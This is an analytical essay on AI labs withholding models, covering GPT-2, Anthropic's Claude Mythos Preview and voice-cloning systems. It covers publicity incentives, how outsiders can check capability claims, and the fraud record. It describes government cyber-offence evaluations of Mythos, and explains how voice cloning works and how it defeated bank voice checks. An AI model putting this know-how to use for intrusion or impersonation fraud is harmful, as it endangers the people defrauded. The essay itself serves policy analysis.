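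For a rival in DeepSeek's position, p was probably high before July. The announcement may have affected how much it spent or how fast it worked, but there is no good evidence that it did.

### Influence or coincidence?

The olympiad case seems to strengthen the main objection to the idea of a feasibility signal, which is that rivals may have been heading for the same result anyway. The leading laboratories read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff. If they were all heading for the same result, the order of their announcements doesn't show that the first influenced the others.

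The objection holds for some rivals but not others. In the worked example, a company whose p was already above 0.4 had started before the announcement, so the announcement could not cause it to start, although the company might still invest more or give up. Google's olympiad team fits this description, but EleutherAI does not, because its founders set out to copy a particular model. DeepMind in 2020 was in between, since it already had a project under way and GPT-3 helped to enlarge it.

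Dated records would settle many of these cases. If a company had reserved computing capacity for a large training run before its competitor's announcement, the announcement did not cause the run, though it probably mattered if the company doubled its reservation the following week. Companies rarely publish such records, so outsiders usually rely on when papers and models appeared. Those dates can rule out influence, as they do for Google's olympiad score, but they cannot establish it, because a project that finishes a year after an announcement may have started two years before it.

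Participants' accounts are stronger evidence if they date from the time of the events and come from people with no reason to flatter or to blame. Leahy's message of July 2020 is good evidence by this standard. Schuhmann was recalling events two years later, but LAION's description from 2021 supports his account. A company that wants credit for originality has an incentive to play down what it learned from a competitor, and a developer defending its decision to publish has an incentive to say that everyone else was close to the same capability.

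The details that rivals copy are also evidence of influence. Independent projects tend to differ in arbitrary details such as a model's exact size, so a match in one of these points to influence. Meta, for example, deliberately gave OPT-175B the same number of parameters as GPT-3. A shared choice that is generally sensible, such as training a larger model, is much weaker evidence.

The most informative comparison would be between successes that developers announced and similar ones they hid. DeepMind hid Gopher for a year, so in principle one could check whether competitors moved more slowly in areas where only Gopher had made progress. But such secrets leak. Developers at leading laboratories told Cottier that information sometimes passes informally between these laboratories. In February 2020 a journalist described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on both images and text with massive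 computing power. Cottier thinks the project was probably DALL-E, which OpenAI announced eleven months later, or early work towards it.

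## Is withholding a model a form of publicity, and can outsiders check the claims?

Rivals were a small part of the audience for GPT-2. Most people heard of it through news reports that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. In its February 2019 post, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", but it did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release".

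### How "too dangerous to release" became OpenAI's phrase

Journalists introduced the phrase "too dangerous to release" within a day of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI, although every remark it quoted from the company was milder. Wired ran an article headed "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Seven years later, people were quoting the phrase as OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* opens by saying OpenAI "declared" the model too dangerous to release, and Marcus uses the phrase as a name for the original post.

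The phrase is a defensible summary of OpenAI's decision, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubts about whether the decision was right and presents a worry about large language models in general as a judgment about GPT-2. Miles Brundage of OpenAI accepted part of the blame. He told The Verge (Vincent, 2019) that people should distinguish what OpenAI said from what others said, but that OpenAI "should have been more precise" about which risks came from GPT-2 and which from later systems.

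OpenAI had also helped arrange the coverage. According to The Next Web, it emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Such embargoes are routine, but this one meant that many reports appeared at once on 14 February. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models, and reporters naturally linked the two. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

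Brundage replied that OpenAI had told the journalists about the model's weaknesses and hoped they would find more by trying it. He said some did, though fewer than OpenAI had imagined. An embargo is weak evidence of a publicity scheme, since companies also use embargoes for routine announcements. Letting reporters try the model before specialists did was a worse mistake, because the first people to judge GPT-2 in public were the least able to test it. The decision to withhold the model would probably have made news anyway. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* describes it as the first known case of a major research group citing safety as its reason to keep AI work secret.

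### What the critics said in 2019

Some critics thought the model was too ordinary to deserve the attention. In an essay that Zeus News reposted, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising", a step in the direction the whole field was already going. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human can also spread fake news.

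Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that writing quality rarely limits the people who spread it, since much fake news consists of pieces copied from other stories. Spam filters also look at a sender's internet address and recent activity, so fluent text alone would not get past them. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

VentureBeat reported that the wider community could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results, and that François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, called the affair a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without rigorously assessing them. It also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision to withhold the model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure, because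 no vendor could repair the problem and OpenAI had set no date for publishing.

These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a researcher who could not test GPT-2 could not know that OpenAI had exaggerated its dangers. EFF was more careful than most and concluded only that it was hard to say how advanced or frightening the model was.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, criticised the publicity but not the withholding. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had helped build Grover and had withheld its larger versions with much less attention, which shows that a developer can withhold a model without much publicity. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, also disagreed with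 OpenAI, and his team published CTRL in full.

### What the defenders said

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that GPT-2's lapses in logic would not stop people from misusing it, because someone faking public support for a cause needs many short, varied comments, and readers of fake news often want little more than a longer version of the headline. He also disputed that the model was a minor advance, pointing out that it had cut the record perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to under 9.

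Zelikman also defended the hype, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He wanted new laws on AI-generated text, and thought lawmakers and researchers should practise on a case where little was at stake. He would have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed anyone would use the time to pass laws. He thought a plain refusal would move people more than a promise to release the model once the laws improved, because such a promise seems like a threat.

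On this view, withholding a model does good through the publicity it attracts. But the same lawmakers will remember how the warning turned out. If they heard in February that a program was too dangerous to release, and by November anyone could download it with no visible harm, they may take the next warning less seriously.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was torn, but in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) he thought academics who saw nothing special in the model had missed the point. They looked for new methods and found few, whereas every layperson he spoke to was amazed. He had warned about such models before, but people only began to listen once OpenAI demonstrated one.

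He was less sure whether OpenAI should release the weights, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He estimated that a month of training would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with mistakes. Withholding the model would therefore give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But he thought it would not stop a foreign government, whose misuse he feared most, and would keep the model from small organisations that might use it to detect propaganda. His cost estimate matched what the Brown students later reported for their copy.

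### The argument that withholding is publicity

KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a suspicion that many researchers shared, that withholding the model was a form of publicity. Outsiders who cannot see a model have to judge it by how its developer behaves, and withholding it makes it appear powerful. Newspapers are more eager to report a dangerous machine than a better test score. The coverage makes the developer better known, including to investors and job applicants, and makes its safety work look more valuable. A developer with nothing ready to sell also loses no sales by waiting.

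Much of this fits GPT-2. OpenAI had no product in February 2019, so withholding the weights cost it no revenue. It ended the release strategy section of its post with "we're hiring". It was also changing from a non-profit into a company that could take investors' money. Vincent called it a non-profit in February, and MIT Technology Review called it a for-profit in August.

It is harder to establish that the attention brought OpenAI money. Nobody has shown that an investor or a researcher chose OpenAI because of the GPT-2 coverage, and many researchers reacted with contempt. OpenAI's staff had also worried about the model in private for months before they announced it, when their worry could bring no publicity. OpenAI could have gained from exaggerating, but that doesn't show that it did.

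### When should outsiders believe such a claim?

Firms in many industries announce products long before they can deliver them, and software buyers call the ones that never arrive vaporware. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that an early announcement can decide whether a new product displaces an old one, because some buyers wait for the new product instead of buying what is already on sale. A firm may therefore gain from an announcement even if the product is late or disappointing.

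Economists call a claim cheap talk if making it costs nothing, whether or not it is true. A claim is more credible if a bluffer would find it expensive. Suppose a company with an ordinary model is thinking of calling it dangerous and withholding it. The bluff pays if

*B > L + q × R*

where B is the value of the attention, L is the revenue the company loses by withholding the model, q is the chance that outsiders expose the bluff, and R is what exposure would cost. Let B be 50, L be 5 and R be 100. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, the bluff costs 25 on average and is worth trying. If they have a 60% chance, it costs 65 and is not. Outsiders should therefore put more trust in a company that expects others to test its claims soon, and that will need people to believe its next announcement.

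By this standard, GPT-2 was a mixed case. OpenAI had published a small version and the method, so others were likely to find out what the large model could do, and they did within months. But the claim that it "could be used for spam" was so vague that no test could have embarrassed the company much, which keeps R low. Anthropic took a bigger risk with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it claimed to have found specific flaws in specific programs, and the programs' maintainers could say whether those flaws existed.

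80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) puts the revenue Anthropic was losing by not releasing the model in the billions. If so, withholding the model was an expensive way to get attention. But the estimate holds only if Mythos was good enough to earn billions, which is part of what the sceptics doubted, and if Anthropic had the computing power to serve that many customers.

A deeper problem with treating lost revenue as proof is that a company gives up less by withholding a mediocre model than a remarkable one, because the mediocre model would have sold little anyway. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. An employer can learn something about ability from a degree, for example, if weak students find it harder to earn. Withholding a model doesn't meet this condition, so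 lost revenue is persuasive only once outsiders have some other reason to think the model would have sold.

Later events can provide that reason. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class two months after the announcement, so it evidently had something to sell. But it therefore gave up only about two months of public sales, and it had planned to charge its partners for Mythos once their free credits ran out.

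Even a sincere warning is good marketing, so the headlines look the same whether or not the company means it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend who thought it "impossible to disentangle" real concern from fearmongering as a marketing strategy, and who concluded that governments should oversee releases instead of leaving them to companies.

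### The same dispute over Mythos

In that April 2026 essay, Marcus guessed that Mythos was less alarming than Anthropic suggested, but credited the company with "admirable restraint". By June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5, he had lost patience and described a routine of "scare, hype, release". He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, had all signed the GPT-2 post.

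Some of the same people were involved in both announcements, and they certainly knew from experience how the press would react. But this is thin evidence of a routine, because the two announcements were seven years apart and Anthropic released a series of Claude models in the ordinary way in between. If withholding models were such reliable marketing, the company would probably have done it more often.

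In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport questioned how much of an advance the model was. He pointed out that language models had been exploiting software flaws for years. In one experiment published in 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it. Anthropic had already reported that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and now it was reporting thousands for Mythos. On a standard test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this solid incremental progress.

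The apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. The Decoder also reports that when Anthropic asked both models to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times. A model that is modestly better at finding or reproducing flaws can be far better at exploiting them, since an attack may need many steps to work one after another. But Newport cites a security researcher who objects that the Firefox attack worked only with common protections switched off, and that it built on flaws Opus had found.

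Newport's other main evidence was that cheap models could do the same job. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle tested eight open-weight models on a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. A reader commenting beneath the essay quoted Aisle's own report to show why this comparison is weak. Fort's team had given the models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search for it. The reader added that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because the chief executive of Hugging Face, whom he cited as a separate source, was describing the same work.

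Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI and security, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates. A false positive is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. If two tools each find 1,000 real flaws, but one also raises 100 false alarms and the other 99,000, both companies can truthfully announce that their tool found 1,000 flaws. At an hour per report, checking the first tool's reports would take 1,100 hours and the second's 100,000, or about 50 years for one employee. Anthropic's staff did check the serious flaws by hand before reporting them, so the ones they reported were probably mostly real. But outsiders can't tell from this how many candidates the staff rejected.

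Some developers who have to deal with AI-written reports of software flaws were convinced that the reports had improved. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said they had been obviously wrong until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. Neither man was selling an AI model, but both were talking about reports from AI tools in general, so their evidence supports Anthropic's warning about the trend better than its claims about Mythos.

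Academic security experts were divided, though less than the headlines suggested. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of Georgia Tech called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many of his colleagues saw it as more of the same, but he still thought every defender should take Mythos seriously. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Both men noted that people in the security industry, like AI companies, also have an incentive to sound alarmed. Security firms sell protection, corporate security chiefs want budgets, and Martin remarked that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity".

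### Samples and selected users

OpenAI believed its hand-picked GPT-2 samples were "not too unrepresentative", but Cockburn reported that the famous passage about unicorns took ten attempts. If a model writes a good passage only 10% of the time, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Someone who sees only the best passage can't distinguish that model from one that succeeds every time.

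Unselected samples solve much of this problem. KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) notes that OpenAI also published hundreds of them in February, and in May it added about 250,000 for each model and setting. A reader could take 100 of these at random, count the bad ones and estimate the failure rate. Readers still had to trust that OpenAI hadn't filtered the collection, until the company released the model in November and anyone could generate more samples.

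Publishing raw samples would be a poor way to let outsiders check the claims about Mythos, because a random selection of working attacks on unpatched software would release much of what the developer was trying to withhold.

A developer can instead let selected people use the model and report what they find. These users can choose their own tasks, which is an advantage over reading samples. But the developer chooses the users, and OpenAI's partners also needed its approval to publish. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos included Amazon and Google, which had invested in the company, and any partner that finds a vulnerability in its own software has reason to keep the details private. Praise from such a partner is better evidence than a press release, but weaker evidence than a complaint would be.

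### The UK government's tests

When GPT-2 was announced, no public body could test the model and publish the results. By 2026, Britain had the AI Security Institute. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute had been running the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. It could do this without judging Anthropic's motives.

The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. The institute first tested Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos completed 73% of them. Other recent models did nearly as well on separate, similar tasks, which fits Newport's description of steady progress.

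Mythos stood out when it had to combine such skills. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture completely and which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The tests partly support both sides, because they contradict the suggestion that Mythos was merely Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, but also show it improving on a capability that was already growing fast.

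Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, finished the same network in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). That difference alone could be luck. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that network before.

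The simulated network had almost no defences. Martin compared attacking it to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute therefore showed that Mythos could plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it would succeed against a company with alert security staff. It did not test Anthropic's most widely quoted claim, that Mythos had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in real software. The institute could test the model only because Anthropic gave it access, which a company that feared the result could have refused.

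### Sealing the evidence with a hash

Software makers had not yet repaired about 99% of those flaws, so Anthropic could not publish most of them without helping attackers. It used hash commitments instead. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) publishes a short code computed from each hidden document, and Anthropic promised to reveal the documents once the flaws were fixed.

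A hash function turns any text or number into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and a slightly different input gives a very different one. A toy version squares a number and keeps the last three digits.

Suppose a researcher discovers in April that line 4071 of a program contains a flaw. She squares 4071, gets 16,573,041, and publishes the last three digits, 041, as a code. Nobody can tell from the code where the flaw is. In July, after the repair, she reveals the number 4071, and anyone can square it and confirm that it matches the code. If she had found the flaw on line 4072 and later claimed it was on line 4071, the published code would have been 184, which would not match.

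The toy version is easy to cheat. The number 5071 also gives 041, so she could name either line in July. In April, an attacker could also try every line number and get a short list of possibilities. Real hash functions prevent the first trick by having far more possible codes. Anthropic used SHA-3, whose standard versions have at least 10⁶⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same one. To prevent the second trick, a careful researcher adds a long random string to the document before computing the code, so that nobody can check a guess about the contents.

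When Anthropic reveals a document that matches its code, outsiders know that it had that document in April. It cannot have written the report after someone else found the flaw, or improved it since April. Together with a repair and confirmation from the software's maintainers, this is strong evidence that Anthropic knew about a real flaw when it said so.

The code doesn't show how Anthropic found the flaw. A human expert might have done most of the work, or the model might have produced a hundred false alarms first. Publishing every document won't settle Khlaaf's question about false positives, or the doubt another friend of Marcus's raised about what role humans had played. A hash commitment protects mainly against backdating, which these critics did not suspect.

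Before Anthropic opens a commitment, the code proves even less. Anyone can compute a code from any text, so a thousand codes are not evidence of a thousand flaws. A dishonest company could publish codes for every vague suspicion, then reveal only those that turned out to be right. Outsiders can guard against this by tracking how many commitments Anthropic opens. If it eventually opens nearly all of them and maintainers confirm the flaws, it had little room to be selective. If it leaves most of them sealed for years, readers should credit it only with the ones it opened.

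## What happened with withheld voice generators?

Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft announced voice generators in 2023 and 2024 but withheld them. Commercial services were already selling similar voice cloning to the public, so outsiders could judge the technology by trying it themselves.

A voice-cloning program takes a text and a short recording of somebody speaking, and produces a new recording in which that person seems to read the text. A fraudster can telephone a mother in her son's voice and ask for money, and a political operative can fake a statement by a candidate. A thief may also be able to pass the automated voice checks that some banks use to identify customers by telephone. Fraudsters had already used a synthetic voice in the chief executive fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe discussed in 2020.

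### How a model learns to copy a voice

Meta published the most detailed account of its method. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues) describes training one version of the model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours in six languages. During training, the researchers hid part of each recording, and the model had to fill the gap using the surrounding sound and a transcript of the whole passage. A model can do this well only if it continues in the same voice, at the same pace and with the same background noise. The recordings don't need labels for the speaker's name or mood.

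The model also clones voices by filling a gap. The user supplies a sample of a person speaking, followed by a blank, and a transcript that covers both. The model fills the blank with the rest of the transcript, spoken in that person's voice. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because the model needs no extra training on the person.

Voicebox fills the gap by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into speech. Let x₀ be a piece of noise and x₁ the real sound. Leaving out a tiny correction, the training program mixes them like this:

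*xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁*

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all speech). The model learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change from the noise to the speech. Suppose one number in the real recording is 10 and the noise in its place is 2. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 6, and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8. To generate speech, the model starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps in the direction it predicts.

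Voicebox can produce good speech in fewer than ten of these steps. Le and colleagues report that it is up to 20 times as fast as VALL-E, an earlier Microsoft system. Its speech was also easier to understand, with a word error rate of 1.9% compared with VALL-E's 5.9%, and closer to the target voice, with a similarity score of 0.681 compared with 0.580.

### Three systems and the reasons for withholding them

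Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and said it needed only two seconds of somebody's speech to imitate their voice, so a voicemail greeting would be enough. Meta published the paper, audio samples and a description of a detector for Voicebox's speech, but withheld the code and weights because of the risk of misuse. The paper gave skilled researchers a design to imitate. The detector was less useful to the public, since nobody outside Meta could generate the speech it was designed to detect.

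OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and previewed its voice-cloning ability on 29 March 2024. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) presents samples that partners made from 15-second recordings but gives few technical details. The company held back the model because of the potential for misuse, especially in an election year, and said it would decide later whether to release it widely. *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* (Edwards, 2024) reports that OpenAI had planned to let developers sign up for a pilot that spring, then scaled it back after thinking more about the ethics.

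Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024 with a paper and samples, some made from three-second recordings. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page lists impersonation and fooling voice identification as risks and describes the model as purely a research project, but it does not quite give the risks as the reason for withholding the model.

Microsoft also said that VALL-E 2 was the first such system to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft cautioned that the result came from only two collections of recordings, LibriSpeech and VCTK. LibriSpeech consists of people reading audiobooks, and Le and colleagues describe VCTK as clean studio recordings of about 100 speakers with little variety in style. Someone reading calmly into a good microphone is easier to imitate than someone sobbing over the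 phone. But a poor phone line also hides a clone's faults, so a fraudster may not need human parity.

| System | Sample | What the developer published | Access by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | 2 seconds | Paper, samples, description of a detector | No known public release |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | 15 seconds | Samples, later an outline of the method | Preset voices for everyone; cloning, through newer models, for approved customers |
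| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | 3 to 10 seconds | Paper, samples | None |

Smith's *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2* contradicts the last row, reporting that Microsoft published the model's weights in two sizes. This is almost certainly wrong. On its own page, Microsoft rules out both a product and wider public access for now. The site that carries Smith's article labels it AI-generated, and the article's technical description doesn't match Microsoft's. The article presents "grouped code modeling" as a separate stage that drafts the content of the speech, whereas Microsoft describes it as a way of bundling the codes that represent sound, so that the model has fewer of them to produce.

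### From Voicebox's paper to a free download

Meta's paper helped outsiders build a similar model without Voicebox's weights. Voicebox relied on a second model to decide how long each sound should last, and on software that lined up the text with the audio. In June 2024, *E2 TTS* (Eskimez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a gap-filling model could work without either. The Microsoft researchers padded the text with filler symbols and let the model work out the timing itself. They reported results comparable to Voicebox's or better.

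Four months later, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University publicly released a model with all its code and weights. *F5-TTS* (2024) credits E2 TTS with proving the simpler approach feasible, so Microsoft's paper gave them both a method and evidence that it could work. But E2 TTS learned slowly and was unreliable. The Shanghai group changed how the model processed text and trained it on 100,000 hours of public recordings in several languages. Their model generates ten seconds of speech in about a second and a half.

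F5-TTS is also small. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) reports that its best released version has 336 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the largest GPT-2, and rates it at or near the best in the field. The paper also notes that many other leading voice cloners were not public, so Meta and Microsoft were not unusual in withholding theirs.

F5-TTS clearly descends from Voicebox. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS* (2025) describes F5-TTS as learning by the same text-guided gap-filling that Meta used. It was released about 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox, a reasonable estimate of the wait for an open-weight model of this kind. But Meta isn't responsible for the whole delay or for everything that followed, because other researchers had already worked on filling gaps in speech and on flow matching, and might have combined them without Meta's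 paper. YourTTS, which Le and colleagues compared with Voicebox, could also already clone voices, though less well, and its developers had published it.

*X-Voice* (2026) builds on F5-TTS to clone voices across 30 languages, which would let someone imitate a person in a language that person doesn't speak. The sequence from Voicebox to X-Voice is another example of what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade.

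### How OpenAI opened Voice Engine in parts

OpenAI took a different course and sold access to its Voice Engine model while withholding the ability to choose whose voice it copied. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. In November 2023, OpenAI also let developers use it through an API with six preset voices, each based on 15 seconds of a professional actor's speech. Willison (2024), who had built a program on that API, was surprised to learn how short the recordings were. The public had thus been using Voice Engine for months before OpenAI previewed it.

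Partners using the model had to get the speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also put a hidden mark in the audio to trace where a recording came from, and monitored how partners used the model.

Doctors at Lifespan, a Rhode Island health system that partnered with OpenAI, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They needed only a short sample, which they took from a video she had recorded for a school project. Because OpenAI withheld the model, other patients who could benefit in the same way had no access to it through the company.

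OpenAI later sold voice cloning to selected customers. In December 2025, nearly 21 months after the preview, Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) announced broader access to a product called Custom Voices for "eligible customers", who had to contact OpenAI's sales staff. In September 2026, OpenAI extended custom voices to a model that can listen and speak at once (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). These products use newer models, so OpenAI gradually released the capability without releasing Voice Engine itself.

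As of autumn 2026, OpenAI still limits voice cloning from a recording to eligible customers, with at most 20 voices per organisation. The speaker must also record a fixed sentence consenting to the copy, and OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different people. A fraudster would need a clone of the victim's voice to fake that sentence, and would then have little need for OpenAI's tool. The check therefore works best against people with no other cloning tool. It may also exclude patients who can no longer speak well enough to read the sentence, unless OpenAI makes an exception.

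In its 2024 preview, OpenAI also proposed a list of prominent people whose voices its system would refuse to imitate. Its 2026 instructions describe the consent check but no such list. OpenAI lets any API customer create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. It forbids customers to ask for a named person's voice, but admits that the voices may not be unique.

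OpenAI introduced its original speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, in its API in November 2023 and plans to shut them down on 6 January 2027. That will retire the public version of Voice Engine without OpenAI ever having opened voice cloning to everyone. OpenAI has now restricted cloning for about four years, compared with the nine months it withheld GPT-2.

### What the public could already use

ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, opened its voice cloning to the public in January 2023, five months before Meta announced Voicebox. Within days, anonymous users had cloned celebrities' voices to say abusive things, so the company limited cloning to paying customers. That February, the journalist Joseph Cox used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to pass the telephone voice check on his Lloyds Bank account.

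Withholding Voicebox or VALL-E 2 therefore barely delayed access to voice cloning for people who could pay a small fee. Voice Engine is a slightly different case because OpenAI built it in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened to the public. Releasing its cloning immediately might have given fraudsters access a few weeks or months earlier. By the time OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, the public had been able to clone voices for more than a year.

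Large companies have since entered the market. Google's *Voice replication* guide explains how developers can copy a speaker's voice through its Gemini API. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 in the laboratory while selling much the same ability under rules it could enforce. Its "personal voice" service requires a recording of the speaker's consent.

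Customers can also change suppliers easily. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, the technology writer Jason Snell (2026) describes looking for another voice to read his newsletter aloud after OpenAI announced that it would retire its older speech models. He compared services for about a week and chose ElevenLabs, although it would cost him dollars a month instead of pennies. Snell was replacing a preset voice, not cloning anyone, but a fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could switch services in the same way.

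At the time of OpenAI's preview, GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* argued that other companies might not behave responsibly even if OpenAI did. It said the announcement felt less like a product launch than a warning shot.

### What could one company's restraint prevent?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, using ElevenLabs. OpenAI's Voice Engine had existed for more than a year by then, but the company's decision not to offer cloning had no effect on the calls because Carpenter could use ElevenLabs instead.

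ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible only after the calls had gone out. A hosted service can suspend a user's account, whereas the Shanghai group can't stop anyone from using a copy of F5-TTS. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

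The FBI began reporting losses from AI-related fraud separately in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, an average of about $40,000 each. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts their share of the losses at $352 million. These totals include scams that used fake profiles, forged documents and fake videos as well as cloned voices.

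Cloned voices account for little of the AI-related fraud losses that the FBI could identify. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports just over $5 million in losses from "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related total. True losses are probably much higher, since some victims never report the crime and others never learn that the voice was a clone. Criminals may also use cloned voices in investment or business frauds that the FBI counts elsewhere.

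Distress scams would be a small part of online crime losses even if they cost 20 times the reported amount. They would make up about half a percent of the losses listed by type of crime in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which add up to about $20.3 billion.

Many telephone frauds do not require a specific person's voice, so withholding voice cloning does not prevent them. Reported losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, and losses to fake technical support rose from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. These FBI totals do not show how much AI contributed. But a caller pretending to work for the tax office only needs to sound fluent and official, and one of OpenAI's preset voices could do that.

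OpenAI's restraint may still have prevented some harm. ChatGPT had far more users than any specialised voice service, so offering free cloning there would have introduced it to many people who had never thought of looking for it. Some would probably have used it for pranks, harassment or clumsy attempts at fraud. That is a good reason for OpenAI to require consent, but the requirement would have made little difference to somebody like Kramer, who wanted a clone and knew whom to ask.

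### Did the preview make anyone prepare?

OpenAI also hoped the preview would push society to prepare. It wanted banks to phase out identity checks by voice, governments to consider protecting people's voices, and the public to learn that recordings can be faked. It wanted faster progress on tracing where recordings come from, too. The preview could be useful as a warning even if withholding the model didn't delay anyone.

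Banks are the clearest test of whether anyone followed OpenAI's advice, because OpenAI specifically asked them to phase out voice authentication. In November 2024, eight months after the preview, a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to get past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint before moving large sums. By his account, some institutions had not followed the advice 16 months after OpenAI gave it.

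Other banks may have dropped voice checks or added a second test without announcing it, since banks rarely publicise security changes. Even then, it would be hard to attribute those changes to the preview. Cox had shown that a clone could defeat a bank's check 13 months before the preview, and in May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, had written to several large banks about the danger. A bank that had ignored a successful break-in had little reason to act on samples from a company that was withholding its model.

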